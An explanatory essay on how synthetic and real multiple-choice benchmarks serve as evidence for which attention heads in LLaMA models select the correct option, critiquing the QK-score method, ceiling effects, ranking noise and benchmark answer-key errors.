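# Synthetic tests and real datasets as evidence about which attention heads matter in language models

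## What attention heads do and what it means for one to matter

Attention heads are the components of a language model that carry information from one place in a text to another. LLaMA-2-7B, a small open model that Meta released in 2023, has 1,024 of them (32 layers of 32 heads), and Llama-3.1-70B has 5,120. When a model answers a multiple-choice question, it has to connect the question with one of the options and turn that option into a letter. Interpretability researchers, who study the internal workings of neural networks, want to know which heads do this.

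*Listening to the Wise Few* (Tulchinskii, Kushnareva and colleagues, 2024) uses synthetic and real questions to search for "select-and-copy" heads, its term for heads that pick out the right option by its content and pass information about it forward. A simple rule generates the synthetic questions and fixes their wording, the skill they require and the right answer in advance. The real questions come from established benchmarks such as MMLU, a large set of four-option questions on the sciences, the humanities and other fields. Whether the search found such heads depends on what a head computes and on what counts as a head that matters.

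### How a head moves information

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words, punctuation marks or line breaks, and represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer has two main parts. The multi-layer perceptron processes information within a single position in the text, while attention moves information between positions (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*). Both parts add their output to the vector at each position, and later layers take the resulting sum as input. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final token into a probability for every possible next token. If the prompt ends in "Answer:", the model's choice is whichever of "A", "B", "C" and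 "D" has the highest probability.

Inside a head, three learned matrices turn the vector at each position into three shorter ones: a query, a key and a value. The head multiplies the query at position *m* with the key at position *n*, entry by entry, and adds up the products. This sum, the dot product, is large when the two vectors point the same way. The head then converts its dot products into attention weights and uses the weights to average the values:

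$$a_{m,n} = \frac{\exp\left(q_m^\top k_n/\sqrt{d}\right)}{\sum_{j \le m}\exp\left(q_m^\top k_j/\sqrt{d}\right)}, \qquad o_m = \sum_{n \le m} a_{m,n}\, v_n$$

Here *q*, *k* and *v* are the query, key and value, *d* is the number of entries in a query or key, and *o* is the head's output. The sums run only over positions up to *m*, because a token in these models has no access to later tokens. The first formula is the softmax function, which makes all the weights positive and add up to 1.

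If a head at the last of three tokens has scaled dot products of 2, 1 and 0, their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The output is a blend of the three tokens' value vectors, with about two thirds of it from the first token. If the first dot product were 8 instead of 2, its exponential would be about 2,981, the first weight would rise to 0.999, and the output would be almost exactly the first token's value vector. The head would then in effect be copying from one position, with the queries and keys determining which position and the values determining what it copies.

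This is the idea behind select-and-copy heads. The head copies the vector at a token, and by the middle of the network that vector also contains a good deal of information that earlier heads have moved there from other tokens. The line break at the end of an option can therefore hold information about the whole option, even though a line break means little by itself.

Researchers knew about copying heads before anyone applied the idea to exam questions. The best-known type is the induction head. If a text contains A followed by B, and A appears again, an induction head at the second A attends to the earlier B, which helps the model predict that B will follow. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes heads in Claude Haiku 3.5, mostly in early layers, that do this with literal repetitions, and heads in later layers that match more loosely, for instance across languages or between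 rhyming line ends.

Anthropic's researchers also describe a head similar to the select-and-copy head under another name. A November 2025 post in the Transformer Circuits Thread, the company's interpretability series, defines an "answer selection head" as one that pulls the correct answer forward. Its key responds to features for "correct answer", and its query responds to features for being about to answer a multiple-choice question. A feature is a pattern in the model's vectors that stands for some concept.

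### The QK-score

To find heads that select the right option, Tulchinskii and colleagues read an answer from each head using a QK-score, the dot product of the head's query at the last token of the prompt and its key at a token that represents the option. That token was usually the line break after the option's text, but they also tried the option's letter, the full stop after the letter, and a full stop at the end of the option. The line break and the final full stop worked best, which fits how these models process text, since a token can't carry information from text that comes after it.

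Tulchinskii and colleagues give the example of an MMLU question about which singer appeared in the 1992 baseball film *A League of Their Own*. The options are A. Brandy, B. Madonna, C. Garth Brooks and D. Whitney Houston, followed by "I don't know" and "None of the above", which they added to every question and which are never correct. The prompt ends with "Answer:". They show this question for head (14,24) of LLaMA-2-7B, meaning layer 14, head 24, with both counted from zero. They take the head's query at the colon after "Answer" and its keys at the line break after each of the six options. The head's answer is the option whose key has the largest dot product with the query. Here that is B, which is correct.

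Heads in the same model can give different answers to this item. Head (14,4) also gives B, but head (14,20) gives D, even though (14,20) and (14,24) are the two heads that Tulchinskii and colleagues found most robust across their real datasets. A single item is very weak evidence about a head, so they rank heads by accuracy over many questions.

The QK-score resembles an attention weight but leaves out position. LLaMA models use rotary position embedding, which rotates each token's query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position. The dot product that the head uses therefore depends on how far apart the two tokens are. The QK-score omits the rotation, so it equals what the dot product would be if the distance were zero. Tulchinskii and colleagues left the rotation out to find heads that respond to an option's meaning rather than its place in the list.

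Because of that choice, the QK-score and the attention weight can differ in two ways. They can favour different options, and the rotation must then be the cause, since softmax never changes the order of the numbers it receives. The attention weight is also a share of the total over every token in the prompt, while the QK-score compares only the options with one another. A head could rank Madonna first among the six options and still place nearly all its attention on an unrelated token, in which case it would copy almost nothing from Madonna. Tulchinskii and colleagues therefore also report a score taken directly from the attention weights. On MMLU without worked examples in the prompt, the best head of LLaMA-2-7B reached 33.6% by the QK-score and 34.8% by the attention weight, so the difference was small in that case. Still, a high QK-score accuracy is evidence only that a head selects the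 right option, and separate evidence is needed to show that it copies from that option.

### Four senses of "matters"

A researcher who reports that a head matters for multiple-choice questions may mean that the right answer can be read from the head, that the head pushes the model's output towards the right answer, that the model fails without the head, or that the head and a few others are enough to produce the answer. Each claim needs its own test, and a head can pass one and fail another.

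The QK-score measures whether the answer can be read from a head. Someone outside the model, who knows which tokens to compare, computes it, and later layers may not use the same information. Tulchinskii and colleagues often found that a head's accuracy exceeded the model's own, which means the head contains information that the final output does not reflect. This is somewhat hard to reconcile with the idea that the model's answers come from that head.

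Researchers can measure a head's direct effect on a multiple-choice answer by converting the head's output into scores for the possible next tokens and checking how much it raises the score of the correct letter relative to the wrong ones. This measure misses heads that affect the answer through later heads. *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice*, a LessWrong post about the Llama 3 models, relies on a list of the heads with the largest direct effects and warns that such a list gives an incomplete picture for this reason.

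Researchers use ablation to test whether a model fails without certain heads. They replace each of those heads' outputs with zero or with its average over a dataset while the model runs. If accuracy falls more than it does when they ablate the same number of randomly chosen heads, the model depended on the heads being tested.

A head can attend to the right place without having a large effect on the model's output. Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026), in *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?*, gave 17 models patterns such as AAABAAA, with words or symbols in place of the letters, where the correct continuation is B. Many heads attended mostly to the element that occurs only once, which in this pattern is also the answer. Removing those heads did less damage on average than removing random ones. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) reports a similar result in a model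 for tables of data. Two heads in the first layer had almost equally concentrated attention, but only one had a large effect when removed.

Activation patching can test both necessity and sufficiency. Researchers run the model on two prompts that differ in some chosen respect and copy an internal value, such as one head's output, from one run into the other. The change in the answer shows how much of the difference between the prompts is carried by that value.

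Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain that the direction of the copy makes a large difference. Suppose the model answers one prompt correctly (the "clean" run) and an altered version wrongly (the "corrupted" run). Copying corrupted values into the clean run tests what the model needs to keep the right answer, while copying clean values into the corrupted run tests what is enough to restore it. Neither result implies the other. If two heads both select the right option and either one is enough, corrupting one changes nothing because the other still works, but restoring one repairs the answer. If the model needs both, corrupting either head breaks the answer, but restoring only one doesn't repair it. A researcher who ran only one of these tests could therefore overlook both heads.

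"Enough" also has a narrower meaning here than it may seem to because, as Heimersheim and Nanda point out, a value copied from the clean run already reflects everything that earlier layers did with the clean prompt. If copying in the value of a head in layer 17 restores the right answer, that result may depend on a dozen heads in earlier layers. To show that a small set of heads is sufficient, they recommend instead corrupting everything outside the set and checking that the behaviour survives.

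The result also depends on how the two prompts differ. For multiple-choice questions, *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) uses two kinds of corrupted prompt, one that swaps the symbol of the correct option and one that swaps its content. These two experiments could give quite different results for a head that tracks letters and a head that tracks meanings.

In newer models, several heads may share the same keys and values, which complicates testing heads individually. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) avoids this problem by patching each head's output separately. It also requires the effect to exceed both that of the same number of unrelated heads and that of a prompt with the same rule but different tokens.

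None of these measurements is enough on its own to show that a head matters. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, sets a demanding standard: patching should restore the behaviour, ablation should destroy it, a simpler replacement for the heads should preserve it, and the effect should hold on examples that weren't used to find the heads.

### Controlled questions and realistic ones

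Choosing between synthetic and real questions for these measurements involves a trade-off. In the synthetic test of Tulchinskii and colleagues, the right option repeats a word from the question, so a model needs no factual knowledge to answer. This leaves few possible reasons for a head's success, but one is that the head only matches repeated words without using their meaning. An MMLU question is much closer to what researchers want to explain, but success on it may come from knowledge, careful reading or a lucky preference for one answer position, and the score does not distinguish among them.

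Some researchers think that simple tests identify the wrong heads. To find the heads that locate relevant passages in long texts, researchers had looked for heads that were active when a model copied text word for word. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) argues that relevance depends on meaning rather than verbatim repetition. It proposes scoring heads on realistic retrieval tasks instead, by how much attention flows from a question to the documents that answer it.

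Luger and colleagues suspected that one head in Claude Haiku 3.5 attends from a place name to things that do *not* belong with it. They wrote 185 artificial sentences, each listing five cities as belonging to one country, although one was foreign. In 98% of them, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the country's own cities. The artificial sentences made clear a rule that ordinary text had not revealed. But when the researchers returned to ordinary text, many of the head's strongest examples did not clearly fit the rule, and some had nothing to do with places.

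They also examined an answer selection head that earlier work had identified using multiple-choice questions. In general text, the head seemed to help the model repeat earlier content by identifying what the model was about to mention, whether in a dialogue or a sentiment label. None of the examples that activated the head most strongly were multiple-choice questions.

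## Evidence from a controlled synthetic test

Tulchinskii and colleagues built the Simple Synthetic Dataset (SSD) to test whether a model can handle the basic format of a multiple-choice question. The main version has 2,500 items. Each asks a question such as "Which of the following options corresponds to 'optimal'?", and only the quoted word varies. The correct option repeats that word, and three others are random words, with the four in random order under the letters A to D. For "optimal", the options are A. ion, B. optimal, C. coins and D. jackie, followed by "I don't know" and "None of the above".

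SSD keeps the layout of the real questions, with one option per line and a line break after each, so the QK-score works the same way on both. But SSD removes most of the other reasons a head might fail. One MMLU question in the study asks where the Louvre is, and a model that doesn't know can't answer it, however well its heads work. Other real questions include a paragraph to read, or ask for the best ending to a short scene, where people could reasonably disagree. SSD requires no facts and almost no reading, and the rule that generates each item also determines its answer.

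SSD also largely avoids contamination, which occurs when a model's training data includes a benchmark's questions and answers. The training data almost certainly contains the word "optimal" many times, but that doesn't help a model predict where "optimal" will appear in a newly shuffled list. A model could have memorised the answers only if it had trained on a copy of SSD itself.

Failures on SSD are easier to interpret than failures on MMLU, where a gap between a head's accuracy and the model's could have many causes. Without worked examples in the prompt, LLaMA-2-7B struggled to give the right letter even on SSD, while the QK-scores of its best heads usually pointed to the right option. The likeliest explanation is that the model had identified the right option internally but failed to turn it into a letter. In the first version of their paper, Tulchinskii and colleagues reported improvements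 over the model's own answers of up to 60% on SSD, compared with up to 16% on the real benchmarks.

### The two options that are never right

The options "I don't know" and "None of the above" are mainly meant to collect an uncertain model's answers, but they also help to sort the attention heads.

With four options and the right answers spread evenly over A to D, a score of about 25% is hard to interpret. A head can get it by always choosing the same position, by choosing at random, or by responding to the content of the options and usually being wrong. Adding two wrong options, E and F, helps separate these cases. A head that chooses at random falls to one in six, or 16.7%. A head that always chooses the last option moves from D, which is right a quarter of the time, to F, which is never right, so its score falls to nearly zero. A head that responds to content should keep roughly the same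 score, because an added option like "I don't know" is rarely a closer match to the question than the original options.

Tulchinskii and colleagues checked this on the validation splits of their real datasets, the small labelled parts they used to choose heads. They plotted each head's accuracy with four options against its accuracy with six. Heads that did well with four options did about equally well with six, while the large group near 25% with four options had a range of accuracies with six.

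However, a head's score falls to zero only if it favours the last position, which Tulchinskii and colleagues say is the usual case. A head that always chooses A is right a quarter of the time whether there are four options or six. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, they found that all 28 heads in the first layer chose A regardless of the right answer. Each would score about 25% on a balanced test, well above the 16.7% expected from guessing among six options. A score of 25% or 30% on a six-option test is therefore weak evidence until someone has checked how often the head chooses each position.

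Just before the middle of the same model, up to 25 of the 28 heads in a layer chose option F, but this preference had almost disappeared about 70% of the way through the network. Tulchinskii and colleagues interpret this as an "uncertainty sink", with F standing for "I don't know". But F is the last option, and a preference for the last position would produce the same pattern. The paper's main text also gives F as "I don't know", while its printed examples give E as "I don't know" and F as "None of the above". Moving these two options to the middle of the list would show whether the heads respond to their meaning or their position.

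### Near-perfect scores and the ceiling effect

In LLaMA-3.1-8B, the 20 best of 1,024 heads scored between 0.995 and 1.000 on the English version of SSD. Luck can't explain scores this high, even though Tulchinskii and colleagues searched every head for the best ones. A head that guessed among six options would get about 417 of 2,500 items right, and the luckiest of 1,024 such heads would get around 480, or 19%. A preference for one position can't explain the scores either, since the right answer is in any given position only about a quarter of the time.

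One can read the answer to an SSD item almost without error from at least 20 of the model's heads. It is much harder to say which of them are best because of a ceiling effect, where so many heads score near 100% that their order carries little information. The gap between 0.995 and 1.000 is about a dozen questions out of 2,500, or a single question in a version with 200 items, the size that Tulchinskii and colleagues used when they varied the number of options.

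Suppose that 40 heads in a model each get 99.8% of items right in the long run. On a test of 200 items, each has a 67% chance of a perfect score (0.998 to the power of 200), so about 27 would tie for first place. A list of the "top 20" would omit about seven heads with perfect scores, and the tie-breaking rule would determine which ones. On a fresh set of 200 items, a partly different group of heads would tie, so the list would change even though the model was the same.

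The tie-breaking rule could also introduce a bias. When two heads tied for best on a real dataset, Tulchinskii and colleagues chose the one from the lower layer. Such ties were rare because scores on the real datasets are well below 100%. Ties could be common on SSD, and the same rule would then fill the list with heads from early layers.

SSD is therefore much better at ruling heads out than at ranking the ones that pass. A head that scores 40% on a task this simple probably isn't a general mechanism for selecting options. But a head that scores 100% is not a meaningfully stronger candidate than one that scores 99.5%, and a cut-off after the twentieth head is arbitrary if the next few heads score about the same.

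Tulchinskii and colleagues also tested SSD in four languages, using smaller sets of items built the same way. High scores across languages are evidence that a head doesn't depend on English vocabulary or the question's English wording. They are weaker evidence that the head uses meaning, because in each language the right option still repeats a word from the question.

### Up to 24 options

One way around the ceiling is to make the task harder without requiring more knowledge, which Tulchinskii and colleagues did by lengthening the list of options. In their example with ten words, the question asks about "mediterranean", the answer is I, and the two extra options become K and L. The longest version has 24 words plus the two extra options, which uses every letter of the alphabet, so guessing would succeed about 4% of the time.

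When LLaMA-2-7B was given no worked examples, heads (14,24) and (14,20), the two most robust on the real datasets, remained highly accurate with up to 24 options, while the accuracy of the model's own answers fell below chance. This is more informative than a near-perfect score on the standard version, because the right option's key has to score higher than 25 others instead of five. A head with only a slight tendency towards the right option, or with a strong preference for the beginning or end of the list, would start to make mistakes.

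The model's score is strange because it is clearly below chance. Always answering "A" would have been right on roughly one item in 24, which is about chance. To score clearly lower, a model has to give many of its answers to options that are never right, such as the last two. The failure therefore looks more like a systematic preference for certain letters than confusion among the words.

The comparison between the heads and the model isn't entirely even, though. The QK-score leaves out the rotation that makes attention depend on distance, so it doesn't penalize distant options in a long list. When the model answers, its heads use the rotation, and it also has to produce labels like "R" or "W", which are much rarer than "A" or "B" as answers to exam questions. These differences could explain some of the widening gap. Scoring the same heads by their actual attention weights would show how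 much of the stability comes from the heads and how much from the QK-score.

Small differences between heads in this experiment also mean little. With 200 items, a measured accuracy of 90% has a margin of error of about four percentage points. That is precise enough to distinguish a working head from a model below chance, but not to show that one good head performs better than another.

### Other symbols in place of A to D

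If a head selects an option by its content, it should make the same choice when the labels change. Tulchinskii and colleagues tested this by replacing the letters of the four-option version with other sets of symbols, including "ptgU" and a set of punctuation marks. They ran each set with and without the two extra options.

The abstract of the revised paper describes select-and-copy heads as "invariant to label symbols", but the paper's results for LLaMA-2-7B do not support this. The four heads that were most stable across the real datasets, including (14,24) and (14,20), all lost accuracy when the symbols changed. Head (12,0) stayed stable in every condition. The best heads of LLaMA-3-8B were considerably steadier than those of LLaMA-2-7B, so the claim may be roughly right for some models. But invariance can't be a general property of select-and-copy heads if the paper's main examples lack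 it.

Some sensitivity to symbols is unsurprising because the label comes before the option's text, so the vector at the line break can contain information about both. It probably has to, since later layers need to produce the label. Ideally, the label would affect only the value that the head copies, not the key that determines which option it copies from. The drop in QK-score accuracy means that in LLaMA-2-7B the symbols affected which option the head selected.

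Head (5,11) of the same model behaved even more oddly. It did well with every set of symbols when the two extra options were present. Without them, it still did well with the punctuation marks but dropped sharply with "ABCD" and "ptgU", though one would expect a shorter list to make the task easier. Tulchinskii and colleagues leave this anomaly for future research, but the way these models process text narrows down the cause. The extra options come last, and a token can't receive information from later text, so removing them doesn't change the keys of the other four options. If the query also stayed the same, removing two competitors couldn't turn a right answer into a wrong one. The change must therefore be in the query, which is at the end of the prompt and can draw on everything before it. This means the query depends on details of the format that have nothing to do with which word matches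 the question.

A vision-language model shows a similar sensitivity. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) looks for "copy" heads in Qwen2.5-VL by measuring how strongly each head's attention favours one option over the rest. For each set of symbols, it takes the ten heads with the largest average margin. Only four heads are in the top ten for every set, and their attention still varies from one set to another. A test with only one set would have identified ten heads instead of four. The measure does not account for whether the favoured option is correct, so a head can rank highly without selecting the right one.

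### Repeated words and the problem of surface match

The largest problem with SSD is that a head can get every item right by surface match, choosing the option that repeats a word of the question without using its meaning. This problem comes from the same feature that makes SSD so simple.

Induction heads are the best-known heads that work by repetition. Under the strict definition in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, they only look up what followed earlier occurrences of the current token, so they wouldn't solve SSD. The current token at the end of the prompt is the colon after "Answer", and looking up what followed earlier colons doesn't lead to the word "optimal" in particular. So Tulchinskii and colleagues are probably right that select-and-copy heads aren't ordinary induction heads.

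But surface match doesn't require an induction head at the end of the prompt, because an earlier head can detect the repetition. When the model processes "optimal" in option B, the same word has already appeared in the question. A head in an early layer could attend back to it and add a signal to the vector at option B indicating that the word has occurred before. Another head could move the signal to the line break. A head in layer 14 would then need only a query that matches this signal. It would score 100% on SSD and be useless for the question about the singer in *A League of Their Own*, where the right option, "Madonna", doesn't appear in the question.

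Another mechanism could produce the same score. Earlier heads could carry the meaning of "optimal" from the question to the end of the prompt, where the head in layer 14 would compare it with the meaning of each option. This is much closer to what a general mechanism for selecting options would do. Both mechanisms choose B, so SSD accuracy cannot distinguish between them.

*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) gives good reason to think that models have heads of both kinds. It separates "token induction heads", which copy text piece by piece, from "concept induction heads", which copy the meaning of whole words. A word like "cardinals" may reach the model as two tokens, "card" and "inals", neither of which means much in context. Token heads attend to the next piece to be copied, while concept heads attend to the end of the word, where the model is more likely to have assembled its meaning.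 When the researchers ablated the token heads, models lost the ability to copy sequences word for word. The researchers compare the resulting errors to deep dyslexia, a reading disorder in which a patient may read a word aloud as another with a related meaning. Concept heads matter for translation and looser kinds of copying, and the paper describes the two kinds of heads as working in parallel when a model copies meaningful text.

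If both routes are active on an SSD item, they lead to the same answer, so heads that depend on either route can rank near the top. Two of LLaMA-2-7B's five best heads on SSD, (8,8) and (12,15), are not among its best heads on the real datasets, as expected if some high-scoring heads respond only to repetition.

Even for a head that does use meaning, this test is very easy because the wrong options are random words. Rough information about the topic is enough to tell "optimal" from "coins" and "jackie". In a real benchmark, the wrong options are usually related to the question, such as Brandy and Whitney Houston when the answer is another singer.

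In the abstract of the revised paper, Tulchinskii and colleagues claim that select-and-copy heads "solve a synthetic task with zero surface overlap", and they cite this as a reason to distinguish those heads from induction heads. The result would answer much of this objection, but the body of the paper describes no such task and so provides no evidence for the claim. Its synthetic data consists of SSD and its variants, in which the right option overlaps completely with the question. They may have meant that the answer letter doesn't occur in the question's wording, or that the wrong options share nothing with the question, but a head that only detects repetition would succeed in either case.

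### A better item

A small change to SSD would test for surface match directly. The question could be "Which of the following options is another word for 'rapid'?", with the options A. lamp, B. rapid, C. fast and D. coins, plus the usual two extras. The right answer is C, and B is a decoy for any head that responds to repetition. The wording has to change too, because if the question were which option corresponds to "rapid", as in the original SSD, "rapid" would be a correct answer.

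A head that relies on surface match would choose the decoy, B, on nearly every item and score close to zero. A score near zero is more informative than one at chance level because it shows what the head responds to as well as what it fails to do. It would therefore be useful to report how often each head chooses the decoy alongside its accuracy.

A head that compares meanings but is insensitive to the request for *another* word would also choose the decoy, B, because no word is closer in meaning to "rapid" than "rapid" itself. Someone who used only decoy items could mistake this head for one that ignores meaning. Including items with a synonym and three random words but no decoy solves this problem, because a head that compares meanings succeeds on them, while a head that only detects repetition performs at chance.

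| What the head responds to | SSD item: repeated word and three random words | Synonym and three random words | Synonym, repeated word and two random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition of a word | Right option | Guesses | Repeated word |
| Closeness in meaning | Right option | Right option | Mostly the repeated word |
| What the question asks for | Right option | Right option | Right option |
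| Always the first position | Right a quarter of the time | Right a quarter of the time | Right a quarter of the time |

Every head in the table except the one with a fixed position has a perfect score on SSD, but only one has a perfect score on all three kinds of item. The extra items would probably also reduce the ceiling effect, since the scores of heads that now tie near 100% should start to differ.

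Putting the options before the question provides another control. The model then processes each option before it reaches the question, so no option repeats an earlier word, and an early head can't mark the correct one as a repeat. A head that still succeeds must use a query that carries information about the word in the question.

Putting the question last also allows a clean comparison. A researcher could keep the options fixed and change the question from "Which of the following options is another word for 'rapid'?" to "Which of the following options repeats the word 'rapid'?", which moves the right answer from C to B. The keys at the options are the same in both versions because the prompts are identical up to that point, so any change in a head's choice must come from the query. If the head's choice switches from C to B with the question, the head is responding to the instruction. If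 the choice is B both times, the head is responding to repetition or closeness in meaning, and the researcher can use the items without a decoy to determine which.

Synonyms give less control than SSD does. The model needs to know that "fast" is another word for "rapid", and some pairs are open to dispute. Using common words would keep this problem small. Using each pair in both directions, with "rapid" as the answer to "fast" in half the items, would prevent a head from scoring higher by favouring the more frequent word. Translations could be used instead of synonyms. If the question contains "dog" and the right answer is the Spanish "perro", the two words share no sequence of letters that a head could match, and the English word "dog" can serve as the decoy.

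## Evidence from real question sets

Alongside SSD, Tulchinskii and colleagues used four real benchmarks, chosen to cover the main formats of multiple-choice question.

MMLU mostly tests knowledge across 57 subjects. One question is which neurotransmitter a drug for major depression would most likely affect. The answer is serotonin, and the other options are dopamine, acetylcholine and thorazine.

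CosmosQA tests reading comprehension and common sense. In one item, a narrator describes a messy house, money trouble and starting a graduate programme at a much bigger school. The question is what is causing the stress, and the best option is "They are moving to a new university". The word "university" doesn't occur in the paragraph, while two of the wrong options repeat the word "house", so a head that relied on matching words would probably get this item wrong.

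In HellaSwag, a model has to choose the best ending to a short scene. In an item from *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a large comparison of models, a woman is outside with a bucket and a dog that is trying to avoid a bath. In the right ending she gets the dog wet and it runs away again, while in one of the wrong endings she gets into the bathtub with the dog.

HaluDialogue is the dialogue part of HaluEval, a benchmark about models' tendency to make things up, known as hallucination. The model must choose the most suitable next reply in a conversation. In one item, a user asks who is in the film *The Rules of Attraction*. Two options each name an actor, one changes the subject, and one denies that there was a film.

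### Choosing a head with 500 questions

Tulchinskii and colleagues took about 10,000 questions from each set. They measured every head's QK-score accuracy on a fixed 5% of them, about 500 questions, then tested the best head on the rest.

Five hundred questions give only a rough estimate of a head's accuracy. If a head would get 60% right in the long run, the standard error of its score on the validation split is

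$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{500}} \approx 0.022,$$

or 2.2 percentage points. Its measured score would fall between about 56% and 64% in 95% of samples. On the 9,500 test questions, the standard error is only 0.5 points.

Choosing the best of many heads adds an upward bias to this noise. Suppose 20 heads all have a long-run accuracy of 60% and make independent errors. The highest of their validation scores would be about 64% on average, because the top-scoring head has usually beaten its long-run accuracy by chance. If all 1,024 heads of the model were equally good, the highest score would be about 67%. The real bias is smaller, since most heads are much worse than the best ones and heads tend to miss the same questions. The bias doesn't carry over to the test questions, because they weren't used to choose the head. The chosen head's expected test score is its long-run accuracy, which is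 60% in this example.

The test split doesn't make the choice of head any more reliable. If one head has a long-run accuracy of 62% and another 60%, the weaker one would score higher on 500 questions about a quarter of the time, again assuming independent errors. A published test accuracy can therefore be very precise even though which head came out "best" is partly luck. This matters a lot to someone who wants to know which heads matter in the model, though it hardly affects someone who only wants to use the chosen head to answer questions.

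The 500 labelled questions also give the head an advantage over the model, whose baseline answers use no labels. Without worked examples in the prompt, the best heads of LLaMA-3.1-8B beat the model on all four sets, scoring 63.4% to its 38.8% on HellaSwag. With five examples, the model's accuracy rose to 63.6% on HellaSwag and reached 63.7% on MMLU, where the best head scored 63.4% without examples. Much of the head's lead therefore seems to come from the model handling the answer format poorly.

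### Permutation accuracy

To measure how much a score depends on a preference for certain positions or letters, Tulchinskii and colleagues shuffled the texts of the four original options, left the letters and the two extra options in place, and ran every question again. Permutation accuracy is the share of questions answered correctly both times:

$$\mathrm{PA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} I_i\, I_i^{p}$$

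Here *N* is the number of questions. *I* is 1 if the answer to question *i* was right in the original order and 0 otherwise, and *I* with the superscript *p* is defined the same way for the shuffled order.

A head that always chooses A has a permutation accuracy of about 6%, because the right option has to land on A both before and after the shuffle. A head that chose purely by content would make the same choice both times, so its accuracy and permutation accuracy would be equal. On HellaSwag without worked examples, LLaMA-3.1-8B had an accuracy of 38.8% and a permutation accuracy of 22.2%, while the QK-score had 63.4% and 53.6%. So 57% of the model's right answers were still right after the shuffle, compared with 85% for the QK-score.

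Tulchinskii and colleagues chose the best head again after the shuffle, so the two answers to a question may come from different heads. These figures are therefore better evidence about the method than about any one head. Keeping the same head for both runs would test more cleanly whether that head selects by content.

The entry for the instruction-tuned LLaMA-3-8B on HellaSwag also looks wrong. The QK-score's accuracy is 72.5% and its permutation accuracy is 36.3%. If accuracy had stayed at 72.5% after the shuffle, at least 45% of the questions would have been answered correctly both times. Accuracy must therefore have dropped by at least 8.7 points, which a random shuffle of thousands of questions shouldn't cause. The model's own scores in the same column have the same problem, so the most likely explanation is a fault in the shuffled run.

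The paper also includes a direct test of how much letter preferences matter. An existing method called PriDe estimates how strongly a model favours each letter by moving option texts from letter to letter on the validation questions. It then corrects the model's later answers for this preference. Applied to LLaMA-3.1-8B without worked examples, PriDe raised accuracy on HellaSwag from 38.8% to 63.0%, almost exactly the level of the best head. On the other three sets, it also came within about a point of the best head. For this model, the information that the head seems to reveal is therefore also present in the final output once the letter preference is removed. This isn't true of every model. In LLaMA-2-7B, the same correction lowered accuracy on MMLU from 26.7% to 15.5%, and accuracy on HaluDialogue was only 3% after the correction.

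### How far the real sets agree with one another

If one group of heads selected the right option in every kind of question, the same heads should be the most accurate on all four real sets. For each set, Tulchinskii and colleagues list the heads that were in the top 1% by accuracy for every number of worked examples they tried. In a model with 1,024 heads, the top 1% is about ten heads, and only three to five heads met this condition on any one set.

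| Dataset | LLaMA-3.1-8B | LLaMA-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | (16,19), (17,24), (16,26), (17,26) | (14,24), (15,4), (17,0), (14,20) |
| CosmosQA | (17,24), (16,19), (16,26), (17,29) | (14,24), (15,5), (15,4), (15,23), (14,20) |
| HellaSwag | (14,5), (17,24), (17,29), (16,19) | (15,5), (15,4), (18,10), (14,20) |
| HaluDialogue | (14,5), (14,21), (14,2), (17,24) | (14,29), (14,24), (14,26) |

In LLaMA-3.1-8B, only head (17,24) is on all four lists. MMLU and CosmosQA share three heads, but MMLU and HaluDialogue share only (17,24). Three of the four HaluDialogue heads are in layer 14, while all the MMLU and CosmosQA heads are in layers 16 and 17. In LLaMA-2-7B, no head is on every list, and HellaSwag and HaluDialogue share no heads. Even the model's two most robust heads, (14,24) and (14,20), are each missing from one list.

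The rankings from the real sets overlap more when the cut-off is looser. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, 17 heads are in the top 5% (about 51 heads) on all four sets. The rankings are therefore fairly consistent about a broad group of useful heads but inconsistent about which of them are best. Some of the inconsistency must be noise, because gaps of a point or two between heads are within the sampling error of 500 questions. Comparing the rankings from two random halves of MMLU would show how much. If the halves shared only three of their top four heads, for example, there would be no reason to expect two different benchmarks to share more.

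Some of it also reflects real differences between the tasks, or even between prompts for the same task. Tulchinskii and colleagues added explicit instructions at the top of their prompts and compared heads chosen for the new prompts with heads chosen for the original ones. On MMLU, LLaMA-3.1-8B had an accuracy of 64.2% with either choice. On HellaSwag, the head chosen for the new prompts averaged 67.9%, while the one chosen for the original prompt averaged 58.4%. With 1,000 test questions per prompt, this 9.5-point gap is too large to be chance, so changing the instructions changed which head worked best on HellaSwag.

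These comparisons set a reasonable standard for SSD. If a synthetic test's list shared one head in four with MMLU's, it would match MMLU's as closely as HaluDialogue's does, so a low overlap wouldn't by itself show that the synthetic test had failed. Likewise, a high overlap with MMLU alone would be weak evidence about which heads matter for dialogue.

### Errors in the answer keys

A head's accuracy on a benchmark is the rate at which it agrees with the benchmark's answer key, and some answer keys contain errors. For *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts recheck 5,700 MMLU questions, 100 from each subject. They estimate that 6.49% of all MMLU questions contain errors, including wrong keyed answers, several correct options, no correct option, and unclear wording. Of the 100 virology questions, 57 had an error, and about a third of the 100 had the wrong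 answer in the key. Some errors arose when software extracted the text from its source. In college chemistry, for instance, the software sometimes turned the last part of a long question into option A and dropped option D.

At that rate, a validation split of 500 MMLU questions would contain about 32 faulty ones. If they affect all heads equally, they lower every score and leave the ranking mostly unchanged. But they account for about 6.4 points of the score, which is more than the likely gaps between the best heads, so even a moderately uneven effect could change which head ranks first.

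The effect could be uneven if a model has memorised the answer key. Gema and colleagues found that models usually did worse on faulty questions, but in professional law and formal logic they did about as well or better. The researchers suggest that the models may have seen these questions and their wrong answers in training. The law result could also arise without memorisation. The questions assume US law without stating it, which makes them unclear, but a model that makes the same assumption will still match the key.

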